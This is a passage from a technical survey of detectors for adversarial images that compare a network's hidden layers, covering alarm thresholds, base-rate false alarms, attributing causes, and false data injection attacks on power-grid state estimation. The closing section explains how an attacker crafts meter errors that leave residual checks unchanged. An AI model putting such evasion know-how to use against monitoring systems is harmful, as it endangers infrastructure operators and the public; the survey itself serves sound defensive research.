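| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | Cat |
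| 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 | Cat |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 | Cat |
| 4 | 1 | 18 | 1 | Dog |
| Total | 31 | 37 | 12 | |

Three of the four verdicts differ from the answer, so a majority vote flags the input, which a check based on the 98% confidence would not. But if the detector adds up the neighbours across layers instead, "dog" wins by 37 to 31, because the fourth layer's neighbours are much more one-sided than those of the other layers.

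Neither total is very informative unless we know the usual totals for clean images. If this network's early layers often confuse cats with dogs, a three-to-one vote against "dog" may be normal for a clean photograph of a dog. The detectors below differ mainly in how they obtain the verdicts and how they account for normal disagreement.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel's method counts neighbours as in the example, but uses 75 per layer. For each candidate class *j*, it computes a nonconformity score:

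*α*(*x*, *j*) = total number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not *j*

In the example, the scores are 80 − 37 = 43 for "dog", 49 for "cat" and 68 for "bird". The method then compares each score with those of a calibration set of clean, labeled images that the network did not train on. The *p*-value of a class is the share of calibration images whose score for their true label is at least as high as the class's score. The method's answer is the class with the highest *p*-value, and Papernot and McDaniel call that *p*-value the answer's credibility.

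Suppose that 20 of 1,000 calibration images score 43 or more, 12 score 49 or more, and none reaches 68. The answer is still "dog", but its credibility is only 2%. The method also reports its own "confidence", which is one minus the second-highest *p*-value, or 98.8% here. It is high because "cat" fits even worse than "dog", but "dog" also fits badly, as its low credibility shows.

If new clean images come from the same source as the calibration set, the *p*-value of the true class falls below 5% for about 5% of them. An alarm that triggers when credibility is below 5% therefore has a false positive rate of about 5% or less. The method needs no adversarial images for training, but it must store the activations of every training image at every layer.

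Papernot and McDaniel tested it on handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs. Classifying clean images by their neighbours instead of by softmax changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The table shows how many adversarial images each approach labelled correctly.

| Dataset | FGSM, softmax | FGSM, neighbours | BIM, softmax | BIM, neighbours | CW, softmax | CW, neighbours |
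|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 27.1% | 54.9% | 0.7% | 16.8% | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| House numbers | 9.3% | 28.6% | 4.7% | 17.9% | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | 12.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The hidden layers retained enough evidence to recover most labels after CW attacks, but few after BIM attacks. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM gives images some real characteristics of the wrong class, so the images' neighbours change too.

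Most adversarial traffic signs had a credibility below 50%, but flagging every image below that level could also flag up to half of all clean images, so this result does not establish a useful detection rate. In early layers, the neighbours of adversarial traffic signs had a wider mix of labels than those of clean images. An attack can therefore leave the early layers without clear evidence for the original class.

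### Modelling the transitions between layers

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector that learns which combinations of verdicts are normal. The detector uses two kinds of model, both trained only on clean images. One describes the usual activations within a layer. The other describes how the verdict usually changes from one layer to the next. This second kind is closer to a parity relation because it compares two signals.

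Modelling the activations of two layers together would be impractical, since a single layer in one of the networks that Ma and colleagues tested had 802,816 neurons. They instead attach a new softmax step to each layer and train it to predict the image's class, leaving the original network unchanged. With ten classes, each layer gives ten probabilities, and each pair of consecutive layers gives 20. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of a single kind, measures how well those 20 probabilities fit the clean data.

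They illustrate the idea with a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. An early layer might respond to fur, teeth and wings, and a later one to the number of legs and wings. The early layer could reasonably point to "bat" and the later one to "bird", because both animals have two wings. A change from "dog" to "bird" would be much more unusual. A simple vote treats both changes as disagreement, but a model of transitions can accept the first and flag the second.

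The two kinds of model are meant to catch different attacks. According to Ma and colleagues, attacks that change a few pixels a lot tend to activate an unusual set of neurons in the next layer. Attacks that change many pixels slightly tend to activate the usual neurons in the first few layers, but with unusual values.

Across 13 networks and 11 kinds of attack, the combined detector was over 90% accurate. Its false positive rate was below 4% in most cases and below 15% on ImageNet. The attacks included gradient-based methods, added patches and simulated dirt on the lens.

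### SelfChecker's majority vote

SelfChecker, the system that Xiao and colleagues presented in 2021, chooses which layers to count. For every class and layer, it first estimates how densely the training images of that class fill the space of activations:

*f*(*v*) = (1/*mh*) Σ_i *K*((*v* − *v*_i)/*h*)

Here *v*₁ to *v*_m are the layer's activations for the *m* training images of the class, *K* is a bell-shaped curve, and *h* sets its width. This formula is for a single activation, but the system uses a version for many at once. The layer's prediction is the class with the highest density at the new image's activations.

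SelfChecker then chooses the most useful layers for each answer the network can give. It tries every combination of layers on a validation set of ordinary images, some of which the network labels wrongly. A network with 20 layers has 1,048,575 combinations. SelfChecker keeps the one that best balances missed errors against false alarms, so it may use different layers for "cat" than for "dog".

SelfChecker raises an initial alarm if at least half of the selected layers disagree with the network's answer. It then uses further sets of layers, weighted by how often the network confuses each pair of classes, to propose its own answer. If the two answers match, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. This step can also raise an alarm that the first vote missed.

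One of their examples is a handwritten 6 that the network labelled as 1. The network's three convolutional layers gave the verdicts 1, 6 and 6, so a vote would raise an alarm and give the right digit. For a correctly labelled 3, the verdicts were 3, 3 and 2. The layer closest to the output was wrong, but the vote still supported the network's label.

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, later tested the same alarm on adversarial images. On average, it flagged 70% of the test cases that counted as adversarial, at a false positive rate of 4%. Against PGD, it detected 40% of cases on handwritten digits, 67% on small pictures of clothing and 77% on CIFAR-10. These rates mix two kinds of error, because the researchers also counted a clean image as adversarial if the network misclassified it.

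The 2020 observer networks mentioned earlier classify the input at each layer as clean or adversarial instead of predicting its class, and the detector combines their decisions. The detector therefore does not have to interpret disagreements about classes, but the observers must be trained on adversarial examples, so their performance may depend on the attacks in the training data.

### KoALA: two verdicts from one layer

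Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, obtain two verdicts from the same activations, namely the feature vector that the network computes just before its final classification step. They scale this vector, *p*, so that its entries are positive and add up to one. Each class has a prototype vector *c*, usually the average for its training images, and the detector measures the distance between *p* and each prototype in two ways:

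KL(*c*, *p*) = Σ_i *c*_i log(*c*_i / *p*_i)

L₀(*c*, *p*) = number of features for which |*c*_i − *p*_i| > *τμ*

where *μ* is the average difference across all the features and *τ* is 0.75 in the main experiments. Each measure selects the class with the nearest prototype. If they select different classes, the detector flags the input and gives no answer.

For example, take four features and an image with *p* = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

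| Class | Prototype | KL distance | L₀ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.45, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.18 | 2 |
| B | (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.02 | 4 |

The image differs greatly from A in two features and slightly from B in all four. KL selects B and L₀ selects A, so the detector raises an alarm. Because the L₀ threshold is a multiple of the average difference, halving every difference leaves the count unchanged. The count therefore measures how widely the differences are spread, while KL is more sensitive to their size.

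Li and Shoukry argue that an attacker with a limited budget must choose between a few large changes and many small ones, and that each choice disturbs one measure more than the other. They prove that, under certain conditions, no perturbation can make both measures favour the same wrong class. These conditions include that the prototypes of the right and wrong classes are far enough apart in at least one feature, and that the attack changes no feature by more than 3/16 of its original value.

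The second condition is restrictive because it limits the change in the features, and the growth measurements in the previous section show that a small change to the pixels can become a large change in the features. A user also cannot check whether the guarantee covers a particular image, because the first condition depends on the image's true class.

Li and Shoukry tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. CLIP's prototypes came from text such as "a photo of" followed by the class name. Both models were first retrained on clean images so that the two measures would normally agree. Without this step, the ResNet system handled only 5% of clean images correctly.

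With PGD limited to 2/255, 3,345 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images met the theorem's conditions, and the system succeeded on all of them. It succeeded on 42% of the rest, for an overall success rate of 81%. For CLIP, only 510 of 5,000 images met the conditions, although the overall success rate was 85%.

"Success" here includes attacked images that kept their correct label, whether or not the detector flagged them. In a separate comparison that counted only flags, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 64% against PGD and 65% against CW. KoALA⁺, an extended version with added features that keep the prototypes apart, flagged 71% and 69%. Some of the unflagged images may still have had the right label.

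False alarms are harder to assess. With CLIP, the system flagged or mislabelled 2,206 of 5,000 clean images (44%). For the ResNet retrained with the same two measures, reported accuracy on clean images is 74.5%, 85.0% or 94.8%, depending on the experiment. KoALA's recall on CLIP (the share of attacks handled successfully) is 94% in the abstract, but the detailed results give 88% for KoALA⁺ and 94% for a different combination of measures.

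### MACS: comparing the whole sequence of verdicts

Capelli and colleagues published Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS) in December 2025. It keeps a probability for every class at every layer instead of reducing each layer to one vote.

At each layer, the method compresses the activations into a short vector, keeping the directions that the layer's weights amplify most. It groups the vectors of the training images into clusters and records the mix of labels in each cluster. For a new image, it averages these label mixes, weighting each cluster by how strongly the image's vector belongs to it. Suppose cats make up 80% of one cluster and 10% of another. An image that belongs 70% to the first and 30% to the second gets a cat probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% at that layer.

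Placing the probabilities for all the layers side by side gives a table called a classification map, *G*. The method also builds a typical map *P* for each class, using training images that the network classified correctly and confidently. The score is the cosine similarity between the new map and the typical map of the predicted class:

*s* = Σ *P*_{c,k} *G*_{c,k} / (‖*P*‖ ‖*G*‖)

where *c* runs over the classes and *k* over the layers. A score of 1 means that the maps have the same pattern, and a low score raises the alarm.

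Dividing the neighbour counts in the earlier example by 20 gives a small map of this kind. If dog images typically have a "dog" probability of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% at the four layers, with the remainder split equally between the other classes, the suspicious image scores 0.86. Its "cat" result at layer 1 affects the score only a little, because clean dog images are not clearly recognisable as dogs there either. The result at layer 3 affects it more, because most clean dog images are recognisable by that point.

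The main tests used a VGG16 network, with 13 layers in the map, and a vision transformer, with 25. Capelli and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images that each network had classified correctly, attacked them with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and kept the attacks that changed the label. The table compares AUCs for low softmax confidence, MACS and feature squeezing, which checks whether simplifying the image changes the network's output.

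| Attack | VGG16, confidence | VGG16, MACS | VGG16, squeezing | Transformer, confidence | Transformer, MACS | Transformer, squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 51% | 78% | 89% | 56% | 85% | 83% |
| PGD | 50% | 79% | 91% | 55% | 87% | 81% |
| CW | 96% | 90% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 96% | 93% | 89% | 93% | 95% | 91% |

The hidden layers helped most against BIM and PGD, where confidence failed. But on VGG16, they did worse than confidence alone against the other two attacks. Feature squeezing was better overall on VGG16, but it added about 290 times the network's own computing time, compared with 2.8 times for MACS. On the transformer, MACS roughly doubled the total computing time.

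An AUC of 79% still leaves many attacks undetected at a practical threshold. When Capelli and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified clean images, MACS also accepted 73% of PGD images on VGG16 and 53% on the transformer. They trained MACS only on ordinary images, so these figures do not depend on training with examples of the attacks.

### What ordinary mistakes look like

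A network can misclassify a clean image because the object is blurred, partly hidden or similar to another class. Its hidden layers may then disagree with the output, as they do under attack. Xiao and colleagues designed SelfChecker for these mistakes. It flagged 61% of them on average, and wrongly flagged 2% of correct answers.

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common mistakes are. A small handwritten-digit classifier got about 64 of 10,000 test images wrong. SelfChecker flagged about 40 of these errors and about 23 correct answers, so more than a third of its alarms were false. For a ResNet-20 that was wrong 30% of the time on CIFAR-100, SelfChecker flagged 2,468 errors and 493 correct answers, so only one alarm in six was false.

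For detecting ordinary mistakes, hidden layers may add little beyond output confidence. In Capelli and colleagues' tests, confidence separated wrong from right answers with an AUC of 87% on VGG16 and 90% on the transformer, while MACS had an AUC of 83% and 87%. At the threshold that accepted 95% of correct answers, the two methods performed almost equally. MACS accepted 63% and 55% of the mistakes, and confidence accepted 65% and 57%.

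MACS detected PGD images about as well as ordinary mistakes, at 79% and 87%. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust the answer, but it does not show whether there was an attack. Comparing the score with softmax confidence could help distinguish attacks from mistakes, since PGD tends to produce a confident output with unusual hidden-layer activations. But many ordinary mistakes are also confident, as the VGG-16 results on CIFAR-10 showed.

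Some apparent mistakes are errors in the dataset. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images whose neighbours strongly supported a class other than the official label. They found handwritten digits and house numbers with plainly wrong labels, such as a 5 labelled as a 1, and others that were ambiguous.

### Whether agreement between layers is evidence

Suppose a layer agrees with the network's output for 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Agreement is then 1.5 times as likely when the answer is correct, so it is only weak evidence of correctness. Disagreement occurs for 10% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so it is four times as likely when the answer is wrong.

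If four such layers made independent errors, agreement by all of them would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by 1.5⁴, or about 5. If they always gave the same verdict, the factor would remain 1.5 however many layers the detector consulted. For cases in between, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would determine an average equally precisely:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

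where *n* is the number of layers and *ρ* is the average correlation between their votes. With 20 layers and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9. Adding more layers could never raise it above 2.

Each layer works from the previous one's output, so once an attack has removed the signs of the original class, later layers may all predict the wrong class without adding evidence for it. In a 20-layer network, an attack that changes the prediction from layer 6 onwards produces 15 votes for the wrong class, while one that changes it from layer 16 onwards produces only five. A majority vote would miss the first attack and catch the second, so its result depends partly on how early the change occurs. A model of how predictions change between layers could catch both if the change itself was unusual.

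Xiao and colleagues found that answers were more likely to be correct when more layers agreed with them. The relationship was statistically significant for every dataset and network they tested, with *p*-values no higher than 3 × 10⁻²⁶. Such values all but rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the relationship is. With 10,000 test images, even a weak relationship can be highly significant.

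A comparison in Xiao and colleagues' follow-up suggests that including more layers in the vote can reduce the number of errors it catches. A VGG-16 misclassified 625 of 10,000 pictures of clothing. A vote of all its layers caught 209 of these errors, while a vote of selected layers caught 317, with the false positive rate rising only from 2.5% to 3.5%. Even random sets of layers of the same size caught 280, but with a false positive rate of 5.1%. In the full vote, layers that usually agree with the output can outnumber the few that would reveal an error.

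Frequent disagreement can also have more than one cause. When Li and Shoukry combined three distance measures on CLIP, detection improved, but the attacked model's accuracy collapsed. They concluded that the attack had made the predictions from all three measures almost random. With 200 classes, random predictions rarely match, so the detector raised many alarms. Such an attack is easy to detect because it does not make the measures produce the same wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the comparison can try to make them agree.

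## Setting the alarm threshold and identifying the cause

A layer check gives each image a score, and designers must choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Control engineers can often calculate a threshold from the distribution of the sensor noise. But layer-check scores seldom follow a known distribution, so designers usually set the threshold from the scores of clean images.

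### Calibrating on clean images

To aim for a false positive rate of *α*, Yun and colleagues collect the scores of *n* clean images that played no part in building the detector. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the *k*th as the threshold, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 999 clean scores and a target of 5%, *k* is 950. If the new image is also clean, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top 50, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the detector cannot detect attacks. It requires the calibration images and future clean images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order gives no information about their scores. If future images come from a different camera, for example, the reasoning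 no longer applies.

The rule can set the false-alarm rate only in steps of 1/(*n* + 1). With fewer than 19 clean scores, a 5% target gives a *k* larger than *n*, and the detector never raises an alarm. A target of one false alarm in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 clean images.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that a company normally has only one such set, and an "unlucky" one will produce too many false alarms for as long as the company uses it. They offer a stricter method whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers. Yun and colleagues measured this variation by repeatedly drawing small calibration sets. With a 5% target, one threshold in 20 gave a false positive rate above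 8.3% when the sets had 100 images, and above 6.2% when they had 1,000.

In their main check, they set the threshold on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on another 5,000. The detector flagged 279 of the test images, or 5.58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.98% to 6.25%. This is only just consistent with the 5% target.

### When the images change

Yun and colleagues then altered the test images in harmless ways and measured the false positive rate again, first with the original threshold and then with one recalibrated on images altered in the same way.

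| Change to the images | Original threshold | Recalibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

Recalibration restored the intended rate in every case, but the comparison omits how many attacks the detector still caught. Since most pixelated images scored above the old threshold, the new one must be much higher, and some attacks may fall below it.

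The false positive rate can exceed its target by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. In another test, with random noise of up to 32/255 that did not change the network's answers, a threshold set for 5% false positives gave 17.5%, and one set for 1% gave 12.4%.

The calibration images also need to include every kind of harmless variation the system will encounter. In a related experiment, which compared each image with its unaltered original, a threshold calibrated only on noisy images flagged 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. Calibrating on all three kinds brought each rate to between 4% and 6%.

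Replacing the classifier may require refitting the detector as well as setting a new threshold. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that a new classifier can change both the number and the distribution of the activations that a detector receives.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a perfectly calibrated detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million images are attacks, and the detector flags 99% of attacks and 5% of clean images. It catches 99 attacks but also flags 49,995 clean images, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. The table shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate while still catching 99 attacks.

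| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

The figures in the lower rows are optimistic, because a detector with a higher threshold also misses more attacks. In one of Yun and colleagues' tests, reducing the false positive rate from 5% to 1% lowered the detection rate for FGSM images from 87% to 58%.

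Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) described the same problem for computer networks. In his example, a site logs a million records a day, and 20 of them come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve this rate and expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms that were usually false. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) warned that a high false positive rate would make a detector of adversarial images useless for many security tasks, yet it aimed for a rate just below 5%.

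AUC does not measure what share of alerts will be false, because it stays the same however rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of system, where a detector with an AUC of 88% produced about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. The ratio also depended on which harmless cases were in the test, because the detector flagged some kinds much more often than others.

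The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly controls the share of alarms that are false. It converts each score to a *p*-value against the calibration images, as deep k-nearest neighbours does, and adjusts the threshold according to how many *p*-values are small. Bates and colleagues proved that it keeps the expected share below a chosen limit, again on average over calibration sets. But it does not make rare attacks easier to find. To keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms in the example above, the attacks would need *p*-values of about one in 100,000. That would take roughly 100,000 calibration images, and the attacks would have to score higher than almost all of them.

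Many false alarms may still be acceptable if each one does little harm and a missed attack does a lot. In Yun and colleagues' results for FGSM, the classifier without the detector correctly labelled 92.49% of clean images and 25.75% of attacked ones. With the detector at a 1% false positive rate, the combined system handled 91.77% of clean images and 71.43% of attacked ones correctly. As a rough estimate, if a million images included 100 attacks, the detector would withhold about 7,200 correct answers to stop about 46 more attacks, or roughly 160 for each additional attack stopped.

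Checking only the inputs most likely to be attacks can raise the share of alarms that are justified. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of legitimate interactions. The share of interventions that are justified rises from 8% when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack to 48% when one in 100 is.

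### Persistent faults and single images

Engineers can tolerate a high false alarm rate per reading because faults usually last long enough for the system to check several readings. Suppose a residual exceeds its threshold in 5% of fault-free readings and 99% of faulty ones, with independent noise in each reading. If the system requires four alarms in a row, four fault-free readings will trigger it about six times in a million, and four faulty readings will trigger it 96% of the time.

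An attack may consist of a single image. Running the same check on it again gives the same score, so waiting provides no further evidence. If the image unlocks a door, the attack is over before the next image arrives.

Some attacks last longer, such as a sticker on a road sign that a car films for several seconds. But successive clean frames also resemble each other, so a harmless scene that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. The figure of six in a million would not apply, because it assumes that false alarms are independent.

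An attacker might also send many different adversarial images. Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, argue that defenders should respond to such campaigns rather than try to catch isolated attacks. In a simple mathematical model, they reversed the classifier's decision whenever a detector flagged an input as adversarial. Under normal conditions, this reduced accuracy from 93% to 79%, because most of the reversed decisions had been right. During a campaign, when errors are much more common, reversing some decisions can help. One sign of a campaign is an unusual number of scores near the classifier's decision boundary, although an attacker can avoid this by sending only images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

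Combining evidence from many images also magnifies calibration errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the calibration scores happen to be low, every later image tends to look more suspicious than it should. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect on Fisher's test, a standard way to combine *p*-values. With large samples and three times as many test images as calibration images, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

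### What could have caused the alarm

The right response depends on the cause. A hardware fault calls for a repair, while an attack calls for rejecting the image and investigating where it came from. A network monitored by both an exact check on its calculations and a learned layer check would have this fault signature matrix:

| Cause | Exact check | Learned layer check |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Reacts | Often reacts |
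| Adversarial input | Does not react | Often reacts |
| Unfamiliar input | Does not react | Often reacts |
| Ordinary mistake | Does not react | Sometimes reacts |

Either the exact check or repeating the calculation on a healthy processor can separate a hardware fault from the other causes. The rows for the other causes are almost identical, so telling those causes apart depends on differences in the size or pattern of the learned residuals.

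*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) shows how much these causes can overlap. It tests a score for how stable a network's answer is under mild changes to the image. The score detected PGD images with an AUC of 73% to 83%, depending on attack strength. A version based only on added noise detected unfamiliar photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 91%. The score also helped identify the network's errors in a mixture of clean and attacked images.

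A second score, from a detector designed for unfamiliar inputs, may sometimes help identify the cause of an alarm. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested such detectors. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, four of them had AUCs below 1% against PGD, so attacked images almost always looked more familiar than clean ones. If a layer check raises an alarm and the output looks unusually familiar, the cause could therefore be a PGD attack rather than an unfamiliar object. But on CIFAR-10, the same four detectors had AUCs of 53% to 86% against FGSM and DeepFool, so those attacked images tended to look less familiar than clean ones.

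Attacks and ordinary mistakes are particularly hard to separate. Echauz and colleagues note that both can produce the same output scores, including very confident ones, and argue that no measurement of an input can reveal the intention behind it. If camera noise altered an image exactly as an attacker would, every activation would be the same. Mistakes also far outnumber attacks in the earlier example. A classifier that is right on 92.49% of clean images makes about 75,000 mistakes in a million, compared with 100 attacks. Even if the check flagged every attack and only one mistake in 100, mistakes would cause more than seven times as many alarms as attacks.

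### Training a classifier to separate attacks from faults

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino have trained networks to identify the cause from feature maps. They studied split computing, in which a small device runs a network's first layers and sends the resulting feature map to a server that runs the rest. The server does not have the original image, so it cannot repeat the device's calculation.

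In *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025) assumed that every feature map was corrupted and tried only to determine whether the cause was an attack or a hardware fault. They simulated faults by flipping bits during the device's calculations. They tested five versions of a ResNet-50, which compressed the feature map to between 2 and 12 channels. Accuracy was 93.91% in the best version and 75.91% in the worst, and did not rise steadily with the number of channels. All the feature maps came from only 50 images, which the researchers suggest may explain why the classifiers tended to label too many of them as attacks.

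For *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, published in 2026, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues added clean feature maps and used 2,500 images. With three channels, the classifier had an F1 score of 97.84%. F1 combines how many cases of each kind a classifier finds with how often its answers are right. The classifier added 31% to the number of operations. With 12 channels, the F1 score was 98.65%, although the detailed results for attacks in that version add up to 91% instead of 100%.

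Faults were relatively easy to recognise. In the three-channel version, the values in faulty feature maps had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.70 for clean maps and 0.74 for attacked ones. The classifier never labelled a clean map as faulty, but it labelled 4.42% of clean maps as attacked. At that rate, a million inputs that included 100 attacks would produce about 44,000 false attack reports.

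The test was also narrow. It used only one attack method, which changes the image to increase the overall size of the feature map's values but does nothing to keep the map looking clean. The simulated faults affected only the bits that change a number the most. The test did not include unfamiliar images or an attacker who knew about the classifier. The classifier also needs examples of every cause it is supposed to recognise, whereas a control engineer can derive a fault's signature from the system's equations before the fault ever occurs.

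### Naming the type of attack

*Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes DeClaW, a system that tries to identify the attack method as well as detect the attack. DeClaW compares the values in one layer with their usual distribution on clean images. It calculates 176 statistics, such as how many values are unusually low or high, and a small network uses them to classify the image as clean or as one of 11 types of attack.

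Several attacks were too similar to separate, so the researchers merged those that the system often confused. This left six groups, one of which contained six methods, including CW, DeepFool and the Square attack. With these groups, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 93%. The system flagged 7% of clean images as attacks.

BIM and PGD ended up in different groups even though both repeat small gradient steps, so the statistics may partly reflect each attack's settings. The researchers tested only the default settings, and they did not test the system against an attacker who knew how it worked.

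### Why the layer with the largest residual may not be the source

A detector that compares several layers can report where they disagree most. Unlike the pattern of residuals from a faulty sensor, the location of the disagreement does not identify a broken part, because every layer is working correctly.

The largest residual can appear at a layer that the attack has barely affected. Recovery Testing predicts earlier layers from the last hidden layer. Suppose an attack changes the last layer's features from those of a cat to those of a dog but leaves the fifth layer almost unchanged. The detector will predict a dog's fifth-layer features, and the error will be large because the actual features are still those of a cat. The size of the error also depends on how many activations the layer has and how well the detector can predict them on clean images. Yun and colleagues avoid attributing particular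 attacks to particular layers.

The system also cannot ignore the suspicious layer and continue with the others, as a control system can with a faulty sensor. It has to reject the image, ask a person to review it, or take a new measurement.

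## How attackers defeat residual checks in control systems

Unlike a worn sensor, an attacker who knows the check can choose an error that leaves the residual unchanged. Engineers have studied this problem most thoroughly in power grids.

### False data injection

A grid's control centre collects readings from meters on the power lines and at the buses, the points where lines meet. From these readings it estimates the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each bus, which determines how much power flows along each line. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed the linear version of this estimate. They had first described the attack in 2009, in a shorter paper with the same title. The model is

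*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* lists the *m* readings, *x* contains the *n* unknown state variables, *e* is noise, and *H* depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre calculates the state that best fits the readings:

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

Here *W* gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The residual is *z* − *Hx̂*, and an alarm sounds if its length exceeds a threshold. Like a parity relation, this residual measures the part of the readings that no state could explain.

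Suppose an attacker picks any vector *c* and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

*x̂* + (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*WHc* = *x̂* + *c*

and the new residual is

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The estimate shifts by exactly *c*, but the residual does not change. The false readings are the ones the grid would have produced if its state had been *x* + *c*, so they are consistent with each other.

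For the three flow meters, *H* has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). To make the first flow look 1 higher than it is, the attacker chooses *c* = (1, 0), which gives *Hc* = (1, 0, 1). Readings of (2, 3, 5) become (3, 3, 6), and *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ is still 0. Adding (100, 0, 100) would also leave it at 0.

### Why a lower threshold does not help

Errors of the form *Hc* make up a subspace with as many dimensions as there are unknowns. For the three flow meters, this subspace is the plane *z*₃ = *z*₁ + *z*₂. A linear residual responds only to the part of an error outside the subspace. Lowering the threshold makes the check more sensitive to that part, but an error inside the subspace does not change the residual, however large the error is.

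Accidental faults rarely fall inside this subspace, so a check that detects most of them may still miss attacks.

Adding meters does not remove the subspace of invisible errors either. The fourth and fifth meters from the earlier example duplicate the first and second, so there are still two unknown flows and the subspace still has two dimensions. The extra meters only make the attack more work, because the attacker must now alter meters 1, 3 and 4 to fake the first flow, instead of just 1 and 3.

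An attacker who cannot reach all three meters can still mislead the diagnosis. If the attacker adds 1 to meters 1 and 3 only, *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ stays at 0 but *z*₁ − *z*₄ becomes 1. Chow's voting scheme rules out a fault in meter 1, because it belongs to a relation that still holds, and wrongly identifies meter 4 as faulty. Power engineers already knew that several related errors could give a correct meter the largest residual, and had developed methods for separating them. But Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that those methods start only after the residual has exceeded its threshold.

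A lower threshold restricts attackers who cannot produce an exact match. Suppose the attacker controls only the first flow meter. With noise of 0.1 in each of the three meters, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is about 0.45, so adding 0.2 to the reading triggers an alarm only about 8% of the time. An exact attack can hide an error of any size, but Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that when no exact attack is possible, the hidden error has an upper limit proportional to the gap between the threshold and the residual from ordinary noise.

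### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs to know *H*, but not the true state, the noise or the threshold, because the attack leaves the residual unchanged whatever their values. The attacker must also control every meter whose entry in *Hc* is nonzero. If the attacker controls more than *m* − *n* meters, an exact attack always exists. With three flow meters and two unknown flows, any two meters are enough.

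Real grids can be much more vulnerable than that rule implies. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated attacks on five standard IEEE test grids with between 9 and 300 buses. The largest grid has 1,122 meters, so the rule guarantees an attack only to someone who controls more than 800 of them. In the simulations, four well-chosen meters were enough in every grid, because most buses connect to only a few others. Finding those four in the largest grid took about 0.11 seconds. If a bus is at the end of a single line, its voltage angle affects only four readings: the power entering the grid at each end of the line and the flow measured at each end.

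More specific goals require more meters, as the figures for the 300-bus grid show.

| Attacker's goal | Meters required |
|---|---|
| Any undetected error | 4 |
| A chosen error in one state variable, whatever happens to the others | At most 27 |
| A chosen error in one state variable, with the others unchanged | About 10 in a typical case, fewer than 40 in the worst |
| Chosen errors in ten state variables, with the others unchanged | 55 to 140 |

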